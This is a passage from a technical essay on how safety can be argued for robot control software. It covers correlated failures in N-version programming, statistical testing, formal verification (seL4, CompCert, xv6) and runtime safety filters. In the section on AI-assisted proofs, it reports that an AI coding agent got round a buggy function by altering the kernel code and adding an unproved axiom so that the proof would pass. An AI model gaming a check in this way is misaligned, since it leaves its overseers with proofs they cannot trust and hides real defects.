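Programs can fail together even if their authors share no misconception, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, a given pair would fail together on one input in a million. But both programs fail on one in 100 hard inputs, so the pair actually fails together on one input in 10,000, a hundred times as often. A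 vote among three such programs would reduce failures by a factor of about 3.6, compared with more than 300 if they were independent.

The experiment drew heavy criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a pioneer of N-version programming, and some of his former students. They complained that the programs were small, the programmers were students, and the testing and working methods were too casual. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the errors.

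Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that their critics had also used students and small programs, had published no better failure rates, and had never tested for independence. A NASA study that did test for it, using 20 programs from four universities, confirmed their result. The complaint about size has some merit, and Knight and Leveson had warned from the start that their result might not extend to other programs. But nobody had supplied the evidence a critic would need to claim that larger programs fail independently.

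They did not conclude that diversity is useless. In their data, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004 for groups of three, an improvement of about 17 times. Daniels and Tudor cite Les Hatton's later analysis of the same experiment, which found an improvement of 5 to 9 times. Either improvement would be welcome in a robot, but it would have been nearly 500 times if the programs had failed independently.

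AI has now made extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They generated 69 programs using 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In the million-input run, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures arose where the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

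Using different languages made little difference. Shape of Code counted the coincidences separately for each language and found 426 in Pascal and 424 each in Python and Rust. There were only 429 in total, so nearly all of these inputs must have caused at least two programs to fail in every language.

Voting still helped overall. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. Voting did not help the groups that did fail, because two of their three programs shared an error. Those groups averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than single programs did.

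An engineer could discard those groups after testing, since 416 failures in a million inputs are easy to find, but rarer coincidences are harder to detect. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs failed independently, joint failures would be too rare to worry about. But if joint failures happened once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal any, and the engineers would conclude that the programs were independent. Learned controllers have the same weakness, because two trained separately in the same simulator will both lack experience of whatever the simulator left out.

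Littlewood describes a backup that avoids part of this difficulty. The main program is complex and will contain errors, while the backup is so simple that it may contain none. If the main program fails on one demand in 10,000, and engineers can justify 99 percent confidence that the backup is perfect, the whole system should fail on at most one demand in a million. This assumes that the main program is no more likely to fail if the backup is flawed, which is easier to believe than that two complex programs fail independently. Engineers would need something other than testing, perhaps a mathematical proof, to justify the 99 percent confidence.

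### Prior evidence

Before testing a program, engineers usually know who wrote it, by what methods, and how earlier products turned out. Bayesian statistics combines this prior evidence with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini first worked out the case of an observer with no prior evidence. After t failure-free hours, that observer should give the program a 50 percent chance of running for another t hours without failing.

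Good prior evidence improves those odds, but usually not by much. Suppose a company's method has produced ten programs, all of them extremely reliable. For an observer who started with no opinion of the method, the chance that the next program will be as reliable is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92 percent. The remaining 8 percent is far too high a risk for a machine that could kill someone. An observer who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but tests it for only 1,000, must be nearly that confident before the test starts.

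The main protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. According to Littlewood, assessors considered how the programmers had worked, the results of extensive tests, and an automated analysis of the code. They agreed that this evidence together supported a claim of no more than one failure in 1,000 demands, and a reassessment of the rest of the plant showed that this was enough. Relying less on the software had made the plant's safety easier to justify.

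Daniels and Tudor take a more favourable view of good working methods. They know of no passenger flight on which an aircraft was lost because software certified under the main aviation standard failed to implement its requirements, even though about 27,000 commercial jets are in service and nobody tests aircraft software for billions of hours before certifying it.

This is strong evidence that careful methods work, but it leaves out accidents in which the requirements were wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software did what its requirements specified and pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. The record also took nearly 30 years of flying to build. A humanoid maker could use it as evidence for its own software only if it worked in a similar way on a similar problem, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces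 of software are.

### Simulation

Simulations can now accumulate test hours much faster than physical robots can. If a company simulates 10,000 robots at 100 times normal speed, it will reach three billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap computing had eased the old problem of test length. They added that the doubt is now about the test equipment and whatever decides if each result was correct.

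That doubt can easily outweigh all the evidence the simulation adds. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator omits some situation in which the real robot would fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours. On average, that possibility alone adds one dangerous failure per million hours, which is 1,000 times the target of one per billion. Running more simulated hours will not reduce this risk. The company has to compare the simulator with real robots, which again takes hours of real operation.

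Ariane 5's engineers ran many simulated flights, but they replaced both guidance units with software models, so the error could not appear. The inquiry board concluded that they would have found it by feeding a real unit artificial signals based on the rocket's planned trajectory. Simulation is still very good at finding errors, as the ArduPilot study showed, but finding many errors does not show that few remain.

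### Records from large fleets

Real use exposes a robot to conditions a simulator may lack, such as carpets, crawling children and bad light, but it can take a great deal of use to show that a robot is safe. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) surveys attempts to infer the failure rates of driverless cars from driving records and notes their "extensive mileage requirements". If human drivers in some country kill one person per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to cover 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher.

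Any calculation from a fleet record also assumes that somebody notices and reports every dangerous failure, a condition that Ladkin lists. If owners report only half of these failures, the fleet needs 6/r hours without a report instead of 3/r. Nobody may report a robot arm that swings through an empty kitchen at night, although the same movement would have injured a person standing there.

The most serious problem is that people are exposed to the robot during the test hours. A fleet whose true rate of dangerous failures is exactly the target rate, r, will average three such failures in the 3/r hours that a failure-free test requires, however strict the target is. A worse fleet will average more, and its maker learns this from the injuries. Whether a company may collect evidence by exposing the public to this risk is a moral question that statistics can't answer.

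The company can limit the exposure by starting with a small fleet and expanding it slowly. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for an observer with no prior evidence, a fleet that has run for a million hours without a dangerous failure has a 50 percent chance of running another million without one. If the company then sells enough robots to run nine million hours in the following year, the chance of no dangerous failure in that year is only 10 percent.

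## What a mathematical proof of a program guarantees

A mathematical proof can cover every input to a program, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Computer scientists call the use of such proofs formal verification. It needs a specification written in logic, a mathematical model of the program, and a proof that the model meets the specification.

A small program can limit the speed of a robot's hand to 250 millimetres per second. It receives a requested speed x and outputs 250 if x is above 250, −250 if x is below −250, and x otherwise. The specification is that the output is always between −250 and 250, inclusive. In the first two cases the output is exactly 250 or −250, and in the third x is already in that range, so the program meets its specification. This proof covers all 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit number without testing any of them.

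A program that always outputs 0 would also meet this specification, but the robot would never move. The specification must therefore also require that speeds within the range pass through unchanged. If the limit should have been 25 and somebody typed 250, the proof would still succeed.

A loop may run for years, so a proof cannot cover it by listing cases. Engineers instead look for an invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and that each pass keeps true. By mathematical induction, the invariant then holds after any number of passes.

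People make mistakes in long proofs, so verification engineers write theirs in a formal language and use a program called a proof checker to test whether every step follows a small set of logical rules. Readers then need to trust the checker, but not whoever wrote the proof.

### seL4 and CompCert

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the central program that divides a computer's memory and processor time among other programs. According to its research group, Trustworthy Systems, the original proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code and was 200,000 lines long. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including the kernel's design and much new research.

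The group's 2009 proof establishes that the C code does exactly what the specification says. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe later proofs about the binary code that the processor runs and about the kernel's control of access to memory. In a correctly configured robot, such a kernel would stop a faulty camera program from overwriting the memory of the program that drives the motors.

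Much of the benefit came while the researchers were still writing the proof. Slides from NICTA (2009), the Australian institute where they worked, list 16 errors found by testing and about 460 found during verification. About 150 of the 460 were in the specification.

seL4's developers report that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code, now about 10,000 lines, in more than 15 years of tests and use. Over the same period they found small defects in every kind of code that the proof leaves out, such as the code that starts the kernel. The same people wrote both kinds of code, so the difference is good evidence that the proof made the verified part better, and not just the programmers' care.

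CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C code into a processor's instructions. A small French team spent several person-years writing it and proving that the instructions behave as the C code does. In 2011, other researchers tested 11 compilers with random programs and reported 325 errors. The search used about six years of processor time, according to seL4's developers. CompCert had some errors too, including six cases of wrong output from a part its developers had not yet verified. But the researchers found no errors in the verified part that optimises code, while every other compiler they tested had errors in that part. A reply to Regehr's *Trust, But Verify* mentions that later tests found cases CompCert could not handle, but that it stopped with an error message in those cases, which is much safer than silently producing wrong code.

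These two programs show that complex software can be free of errors, if an error means a departure from the specification. But they are small by the standards of robotics. At the rate seL4 was verified, it would have taken about 365 person-years to verify the 109,504 lines of code that Figure's learned balance controller replaced.

Both proofs also leave out things a robot needs. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, lists what seL4's developers still test, including how fast the kernel runs. Speed matters because a correct command to brake is little use if it arrives half a second late. Sison, in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that the existing specifications don't yet include a suitable description of how the kernel responds to a program running on it. Programmers need that description to prove things about their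 own programs on seL4, so verifying a robot's motor program and its kernel separately doesn't automatically verify the two together.

### A proof about a moving robot

A proof about a robot has to cover its motion as well as its program. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved that a wheeled robot following a certain rule never hits a stationary obstacle. The robot makes a new decision at least once every e seconds. It may always brake, and it may stay put if it has stopped. It may accelerate only if its distance to the nearest obstacle is greater than

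v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(A·e²/2 + e·v),

where v is its speed, b its braking and A its acceleration.

The formula describes the worst case, in which the robot accelerates until its next decision and then has to brake to a standstill:

- while accelerating for e seconds, it travels e·v + A·e²/2 and reaches a speed of v + A·e;
- while braking from that speed, it travels (v + A·e)²/(2b).

Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the formula. Suppose a robot is moving at 1 metre per second, can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and brake at 2 metres per second squared, and has a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. The first distance, covered during the reaction time, is 0.105 metres. The second, covered while braking from 1.1 metres per second, is about 0.303 metres. The robot may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than about 0.41 metres away.

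The invariant is that the distance to the obstacle always exceeds v²/(2b), the robot's braking distance at its current speed. Accelerating keeps this true because the rule permits it only when enough room will remain at the next decision. Braking keeps it true because every centimetre the robot travels also shortens its remaining braking distance by a centimetre. If the invariant is always true, the robot never reaches the obstacle.

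Mitsch and colleagues also proved this for curved paths, using KeYmaera, a program for proofs that combine software decisions with continuous motion. KeYmaera carried out 85 percent of the proof steps automatically. The proof holds for any values of A, b and e and any control program that obeys the rule, so it covers many different robots.

Someone still has to supply the formula's values, including the braking rate b. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, while its program still uses 2. It accelerates when an obstacle is just over 0.41 metres away, then needs 0.71 metres to stop, and hits the obstacle at about 0.78 metres per second. The theorem remains true, but it assumes stronger braking than this robot has. With b set to 1, the formula would have required 0.71 metres, though the robot would then also approach obstacles more slowly on a dry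 floor.

The proof also assumes that the robot knows where the nearest obstacle is, which is false if its sensor misses one. If the robot's laser shines through a glass door 0.3 metres ahead and detects only the wall three metres away, the rule allows the robot to accelerate, and it would hit the door at about 1.26 metres per second. Mitsch and colleagues' version of the rule for inaccurate measurements adds the largest possible error to the required distance. That works for a sensor that is wrong by up to 5 centimetres, but not for one that misses the door.

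Because people move, the corresponding rule for them requires a longer distance and assumes a top speed. If that speed is 1.4 metres per second, the robot in the example must keep about 1.32 metres away before it accelerates. If a child runs towards it at 4 metres per second from that distance, they collide about a quarter of a second later, while the robot is still moving at nearly 0.8 metres per second.

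The guarantee is also weaker. It is only that the robot will be standing still when any contact happens, because the robot can't stop a person from walking into it. A robot that stops just around a blind corner satisfies this. A stricter version of the rule also requires the robot to leave other people and vehicles enough room to stop, if they brake as well as the robot assumes.

The paper also contains an error alongside its proof. Its list of sample distances for moving obstacles repeats the figures for stationary ones, so one entry is 0.61 metres where the proved formula gives 1.70. KeYmaera checked the theorem but not the list. A robot programmed with the listed distances would have been dangerous.

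### The objection that a proof concerns only a model

The wet floor is an example of a problem that the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith raised at a symposium on accidental nuclear war. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argued that the world would not be safe from a computer-caused catastrophe even if programmers could prove that the software for launching missiles on warning was correct.

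Smith's argument starts from the fact that every program depends on a model of the world, which leaves most of the world out. A specification is written in terms of that model. A proof connects the program to the specification, but it can't connect the model to the world, because the world is not a mathematical object. His example, which Ladkin also discusses in *Limiting Program Verification*, was a false alarm in 1960, when an American warning system mistook the rising moon for a massive missile attack. If a specification doesn't account for the moon reflecting radar, a program can meet it perfectly and still raise the alarm.

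James Fetzer, another philosopher, went further in a 1988 article, *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. According to Paulson, he argued that program verification was impossible in principle. Mathematics can prove things about abstract objects, but a running program is a physical process, and we can learn how it will behave only by observing it. Fetzer called mixing the two a category error.

The article caused an uproar. Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989), in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter from ten computer scientists including Nancy Leveson, complained that Fetzer had misrepresented their goal, which had never been an absolute guarantee. They were mostly right about the field's practice, though some of its founders had encouraged the misunderstanding. Tony Hoare, for example, wrote in 1969 that deductive reasoning from a program's text alone could, in principle, reveal all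 the consequences of running it.

Paulson, who created the proof checker used for seL4, replies that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing altogether. Physics also consists of theorems about simplified models, and engineers rely on them to land people on the moon. In *Program and Code*, Hähnle proposes using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on a machine. A proof then gives certainty about the program, and experience has to show that the code behaves like the program.

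Fetzer's gap matters less for a robot than Smith's. Processors sometimes fail, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* mentions that a cosmic ray can change a computer's memory. But millions of identical processors run every day, so engineers have very good evidence about how closely these processors follow their mathematical description. They have much weaker evidence about the floors, doors and children that a particular robot will encounter. Leveson signed the letter against Fetzer but later made a point similar to Smith's. In a passage quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she writes that verification can show "only the consistency of two formal models".

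### Where verified systems went wrong

The dispute did not settle how often these gaps cause problems in practice. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep the same data on several computers. All three had computer-checked proofs but still contained a total of 16 errors.

Eleven of the errors were in the layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. For example, one server crashed when the network delivered only part of a client's request, because its code relied on each request arriving in one piece. Another error let a client insert extra commands, after which the server returned wrong data.

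Two more errors were in specifications or the tests for them. The last three were in the verification tools, and two of these could make the tools accept incorrect programs. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no errors in the verified protocols, the procedures by which the computers agree with each other. Such protocols are notoriously difficult, and the researchers found many known protocol errors in mature systems without proofs.

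Three prototypes are a small sample, but knowing where the errors were is useful to anyone building a robot. The connecting layers had only a few hundred lines of code each, so testers could concentrate on them. The researchers wrote testing tools that detect 13 of the 16 errors. In a robot, the equivalent layer reads the sensors and sends commands to the motor drives. If it passes on degrees where the verified controller expects radians, the proof about the controller does not protect against the mistake.

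### What AI has changed

Until recently, people verified only small programs, mainly because proofs took so much work to write. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, part of a guide to F*, a programming language designed for proofs, says this changed in late 2025, when AI agents became good enough to write long proofs largely by themselves. F*'s developers used agents to produce a verified memory manager for the language OCaml and a verified version of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic, each with more than 100,000 lines of code and proof. gentic.news describes a research system that can prove up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4.

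*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used in teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified its 6,657 lines with many copies of Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, in 102 days, including the time to develop the method. If both men worked on it full time, that is about 0.6 person-years, compared with 25 for seL4. The comparison somewhat overstates how much work AI saved, because seL4's figure includes designing the kernel and the two proofs establish different things.

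The xv6 proof is 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 lines for every line of the kernel, compared with about 27 in seL4's original proof. The xv6 proof is longer partly because it deals directly with the machine instructions and the hardware. It therefore doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, and it covers interrupts, power failures and several processors working at once. The work uncovered 11 errors in xv6, some of which could crash it.

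The two men also found an error in the official mathematical description of the processor, a small example of Fetzer's gap. They dealt with the gap by testing, as Paulson would recommend. They ran short programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and checked that their model allowed every result they observed.

The agents had weaknesses that matter for safety. They were poor at inventing useful concepts, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to supply those, and they sometimes produced more and more lemmas without getting closer to a proof. In one case an agent had to verify a function that contained an error, which it failed to detect. It got around the difficulty by altering the kernel's code and adding a new axiom, a statement the checker accepts without proof. A proof checker can't catch this, because the conclusion does follow from the axiom. People have to read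 the list of axioms, which the project's automatic checks print.

The theorem also guarantees only that xv6 never does anything forbidden, so a kernel that froze forever would satisfy it. A freeze that would be annoying on a desktop computer could permanently stop the program that keeps a humanoid robot upright.

The work of proving was already less of an obstacle for robot control. Most of the steps people had to do by hand for the avoidance rule were simple arithmetic, which AI agents can probably now take over. Engineers could then verify more complicated rules, for arms with many joints or for several robots in one room. But a proof still cannot establish how slippery a floor is. As F*'s developers stress, people also have to check that what the agents proved is what they wanted, and this becomes harder as agents produce more than anyone can read.

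### How far learned controllers can be verified

A learned controller is a long calculation, so in principle engineers can prove things about it. Many neural networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and output the result if it is positive, or 0 if it is not. Imagine a tiny network that reads the distance x to the nearest obstacle, between 0 and 3 metres, and sets the robot's speed to

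max(0, 2x) − max(0, x − 1).

An engineer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 5 metres per second. A quick method bounds each unit separately. The first outputs at most 6 and the second at least 0, so the speed is at most 6, which is too high to prove the limit. A slower method splits the problem into cases by whether each unit is on or off. If x is at most 1, the second unit is off and the speed is 2x, which is at most 2. If x is above 1, the speed is 2x − (x − 1), or x + 1, which is at most 4. The speed therefore never exceeds 4.

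Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units has up to 2^300, about 2 × 10^90, although a good verification program can rule out most of them in large groups. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University used such a program to prove several properties of networks designed to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding. Each network had 300 units and roughly 13,000 parameters, while Figure's balance controller has 10 million parameters. Newer programs can handle much larger networks, but they usually prove only narrow claims, such as that slightly changing the brightness of one particular image will not change how the network classifies it.

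Proving a limit on a single command also doesn't prove that a robot won't fall on someone. To prove that, engineers have to combine the network with a model of the robot's body and follow both through thousands of control-loop cycles. Small uncertainties in each cycle add up, and the calculated range of possible positions can soon become too wide to prove anything useful.

For a network that works from camera images, engineers don't even have a specification to check against. They would like to prove that the robot stops whenever a person is in view, but nobody can write a formula that defines which combinations of a million pixels show a person. If such a formula existed, the robot could use it instead of the network.

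Engineers can avoid some of these problems by checking the network's commands instead of verifying the network itself. The avoidance rule applies however the robot arrived at its decision. Mitsch and colleagues describe how to derive a small monitoring program from their proof, and this program brakes the robot if a command would violate the rule. Their proof is for wheeled robots, which can brake at any time without falling over.

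## Safety functions that limit the main controller

When engineers cannot show that a large control program is safe, they usually add a small, separate program that can override it. The monitor that Mitsch and colleagues derived from their proof is an example. Such a program belongs to a safety function, a part of the control system whose only task is to prevent or limit harm. It can be short because it only has to detect one kind of danger and respond, not stack boxes or cross a room. If careful programmers leave one error in every 1,000 lines, a program as long as the one Figure's learned controller replaced would contain about 110 errors, while a safety program of 300 lines would probably contain none.

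### Detection, evaluation and reaction

A safety function for a factory arm often consists of a light curtain, a safety computer and two power switches called contactors. The light curtain is a row of infrared beams across a gap in the fence that detects anyone who breaks a beam. The safety computer evaluates the signal and determines whether the robot must stop. If so, the contactors cut power to the motors, and brakes then hold the arm. This works for an arm bolted to the floor, but a standing humanoid would fall.

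The arm can move only while every part of the chain permits it, so a cut cable or a failed computer also stops it. The two contactors are wired in series on the power line, so either can cut the power alone. After each stop, the computer checks that both have opened. If one has welded shut, the other will still have stopped the robot, and the computer prevents a restart.

After a stop, the arm stays still until somebody presses a reset button. The reset is needed because a light curtain detects people only as they pass through it. A worker already inside clearing a jam breaks no beam, so a colleague who presses the button without looking can start the robot.

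### Performance levels

The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e. Engineers determine the level from the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which depends on how far the design duplicates its parts, how long the parts last before they fail dangerously, what share of those failures the self-checks detect, and how well the design prevents one cause from disabling both duplicates. Level a allows a probability of up to one in 10,000 per hour, and level e less than one in 10 million. A dangerous failure is one that would stop the function from working when needed, so it can injure someone only if the danger arises before anyone finds the fault.

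In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) reproduce a reference calculation by their employer, Siemens. The calculation covers an emergency-stop button, a safety computer and two contactors, and uses both ISO 13849-1 and a parallel standard, IEC 62061.

| Part of the chain | Dangerous failures per billion hours (ISO 13849-1) | Dangerous failures per billion hours (IEC 62061) |
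|---|---|---|
| Detection (button) | 0.906 | 0.119 |
| Evaluation (safety computer) | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Reaction (two contactors) | 1.45 | 7.30 |
| Whole chain | 7.35 | 12.4 |

By the ISO method, the chain would fail dangerously about once in 136 million hours, which easily meets level e. If 10,000 robots each had such a chain and worked eight hours a day, one chain would fail dangerously about every four or five years. A light curtain used instead of the button would have its own failure rate.

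The two methods' figures for the same pair of contactors differ fivefold, so they are rough estimates. The IEC calculation also assumes that 10 percent of failures would disable both contactors at once. On that assumption, adding a second contactor can reduce the failure rate by at most a factor of ten, however reliable each contactor is.

### What the number leaves out

The figure of 5 in a billion hours covers chip failures but not errors in the program the chips run. Ladkin points out that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical targets for random failures but not for software. It classes software failures as systematic, meaning that they result from design mistakes. Suppose a programmer wants the safety computer to ignore the light curtain for 10 seconds while a pallet passes, but types 100. Anyone could then walk in undetected during the extra 90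 seconds, and the calculated figure would not change.

For software, the standards prescribe development methods instead. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) explains that IEC 61508 lists techniques for each of its safety integrity levels, which run from 1 to 4, and requires more rigour at higher levels. Typical methods are a written specification, a restricted programming language, code reviews and systematic tests. ISO 13849-1 takes the same approach for machinery.

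There is little evidence about how much these methods reduce errors. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly observe in *Software Safety Arguments* that developers justify safety-critical software mainly by appealing to the standards. Graydon and Holloway grant in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that industries such as aviation have a good safety record with software, but conclude that little is known about whether the standards "work", or even what that would mean. It would be hard to compare companies fairly, because accidents are rare and companies that follow a strict standard probably also have more money, more time and more cautious engineers.

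The best evidence is for mathematical proof and comes from seL4's record. The evidence for the other methods in the tables is much weaker, and some aircraft programs certified at the strictest levels still had serious defects. Nobody can calculate a program's failure rate from the fact that its team followed the methods for a high level.

Engineers can also test a small safety function properly. Ladkin explains that a protective function that starts from the same state each time often satisfies the assumptions behind statistical testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, testers need 3,000 demands without a failure. A machine that broke a light curtain's beam every 30 seconds would finish in 25 hours. But the demands must resemble those in real use. Pushing a rod through the middle of the curtain, for example, does not test how it responds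 to a sleeve in bright sunlight.

### Keeping a safe distance

A light curtain is useful only if the robot stops before the person reaches it. Ding and colleagues give the formula that another standard, ISO 13855, uses for the minimum distance between the curtain and the danger:

S = K × T + C.

K is the person's assumed speed, which the standard sets at 1,600 millimetres per second for walking. T is the total time from when a beam is broken until the robot stops. C allows for how far a person's arm can reach through the curtain before breaking a beam, and equals 8 × (d − 14) millimetres for a curtain that detects objects d millimetres thick. If the robot stops 0.3 seconds after a beam is broken and the curtain detects objects 30 millimetres thick, the curtain must be 1,600 × 0.3 + 128, or 608 millimetres, from the robot's reach.

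Ding and colleagues built a cell around a Unitree G1 that stopped by coming to a balanced standstill with its power on. The light curtain responded in 11 milliseconds and the safety computer took up to 40, but the robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. They put the worst total at about 1.1 seconds, which requires a distance of 1.9 metres with the same kind of curtain, more than the short side of their 3-by-1.5-metre workspace. If the radio message to the robot took the full 192 milliseconds the system tolerates, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds and the distance about 2.2 metres. A robot walking towards the curtain would need an even greater distance.

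Speed and separation monitoring applies the same reasoning continuously. A scanner measures the distance to the nearest person, and the safety function lets the robot move only as fast as that distance allows. If the robot moves at speed v, takes a time t to react and brakes at a rate b, the required distance is

S = K × (t + v/b) + v × t + v²/(2b) + C.

The K term is the distance the person covers before the robot stands still. The next two are the distances the robot covers while reacting and braking. For a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, braking of 5 metres per second squared and an allowance C of 0.1 metres, the arm needs:

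- 1.50 metres of clearance to move at 2 metres per second;
- 0.78 metres to move at 1 metre per second;
- 0.37 metres to move at 0.25 metres per second.

The arm can therefore work at full speed while nobody is near and slow down in stages as someone approaches. As with the avoidance rule for wheeled robots, the guarantee fails if the person runs.

### Handing control to a simpler program

A simple controller can sometimes do better than stopping the machine. In the Simplex arrangement, a complex controller that nobody fully trusts normally runs the machine, while a monitor checks the machine's state. When the machine nears a state from which a simple, well-understood controller could no longer recover it, the monitor switches control to the simple controller. This controller resembles Littlewood's backup, which is simple enough to be free of errors.

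Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tried this on a pole that a small neural network kept upright at the end of a rotating arm. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor combined the angles and speeds of the pole and arm into a single number, which was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the simple controller should be able to recover. The simple controller took over at 1 and kept control until the number fell to 0.1, so that the two controllers did not keep switching back and forth. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network began to lose control of it, and the simple controller brought it back.

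The calculated region has to be smaller than the real one, or the monitor will switch too late. Nesti and colleagues sampled points along its edge while varying the properties of the simulated pole by 5 percent, and found none from which the simple controller failed, though they acknowledge that sampling can't prove no such point exists. A full guarantee would also require the monitor to predict the effect of the next command, since one bad command could carry the pole past the edge between two checks. They left out this prediction because the computer had little time and memory to spare, and relied on the wide margin instead.

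They also fitted a wheeled rover with a neural network that steered it down a corridor. A laser scanner measured the distance to obstacles. As the rover got closer to one, the safety program capped its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1 metre per second, and finally stopped it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the program commanded a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated cyberattack that doubled the network's top speed from 1 to 2 metres per second, the program slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor.

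The rover also shows that a supervisor can depend on the program it supervises. The corridor was only two metres wide, so large safety zones at the sides would have caused many needless stops. Nesti and colleagues made these zones smaller, partly because the network never commanded more than 1 metre per second, a limit that the simulated attack removed.

A cautious region also makes the simple controller interrupt more often than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by giving the monitor several backup controllers to choose from. In their tests, which included a physical robot following a path, this kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

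### Changing a command as little as possible

A control barrier function corrects the main controller's commands instead of replacing the controller. Engineers choose a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe set. The program then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α × h,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to the edge, it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

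Suppose a robot moves straight towards a wall and must stay at least 0.2 metres from it. Let h be its distance from the wall minus 0.2 metres. If the robot approaches at speed v, h falls at the rate v, and the inequality becomes

v ≤ α × h.

With α set to 2 per second, a robot 0.7 metres from the wall has an h of 0.5 and may approach at up to 1 metre per second. If its controller commands 0.8 metres per second, the filter passes the command unchanged. At 0.4 metres from the wall, the limit is 0.4 metres per second, so the filter halves the same command. Even if the controller keeps commanding full speed, h shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t) and never reaches zero.

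A larger α lets the robot approach faster but requires stronger brakes. A robot that follows the limit exactly has to brake at α × v, which in this example is 2 metres per second squared at a speed of 1 metre per second. With α set to 10, it would have to brake five times as hard at the same speed. If its brakes are too weak for that, the robot will exceed the limit and can hit the wall, even though its controller was designed to satisfy the inequality.

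If someone walks towards the robot at w metres per second, the limit tightens to v ≤ α × h − w. With h at 0.5 and w at 1.4, v can be at most −0.4, so the robot has to back away at 0.4 metres per second or faster. If there is a wall behind it, no command satisfies the inequality.

An arm needs one such inequality for each of many points on its surface. The program searches for the joint speeds that satisfy all of them and differ least from what the main controller requested. It doesn't need to know how the controller works. *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) added a barrier function to the learned walking controller of a real G1, which then avoided obstacles indoors and outdoors. The safety guarantee is only probabilistic, because the filter has to predict how a learned controller will carry out the corrected command.

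### Filters on learned controllers

Several groups have tested barrier functions on π0.5, a learned model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) ran 1,600 simulated attempts per method at tabletop tasks with obstacles. They compared their filter with the one from *VLSA* (2025). In the *VLSA* filter, an AI model that interprets images and text picks out the most critical obstacle, and a barrier function then corrects the arm's movement.

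| Method | Completed the task (%) | Avoided collisions (%) | Did both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 49.1 | 23.1 | 18.3 |
| VLSA | 68.1 | 73.0 | 54.4 |
| VLPSA, ignoring the object in the gripper | 52.2 | 76.7 | 38.0 |
| VLPSA | 55.5 | 91.2 | 52.1 |

Both complete filters made the robot safer and more successful, partly because collisions had been ruining its attempts. A complete filter should in principle prevent every collision, but even with the best filter, about one attempt in 11 ended in one, which would be far too many if the obstacle were a person. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute these collisions to obstacles that the cameras did not detect, objects that slipped in the gripper, and flaws in the simulator. The filter also worked on a real arm with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way, but this demonstration did not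 measure a collision rate.

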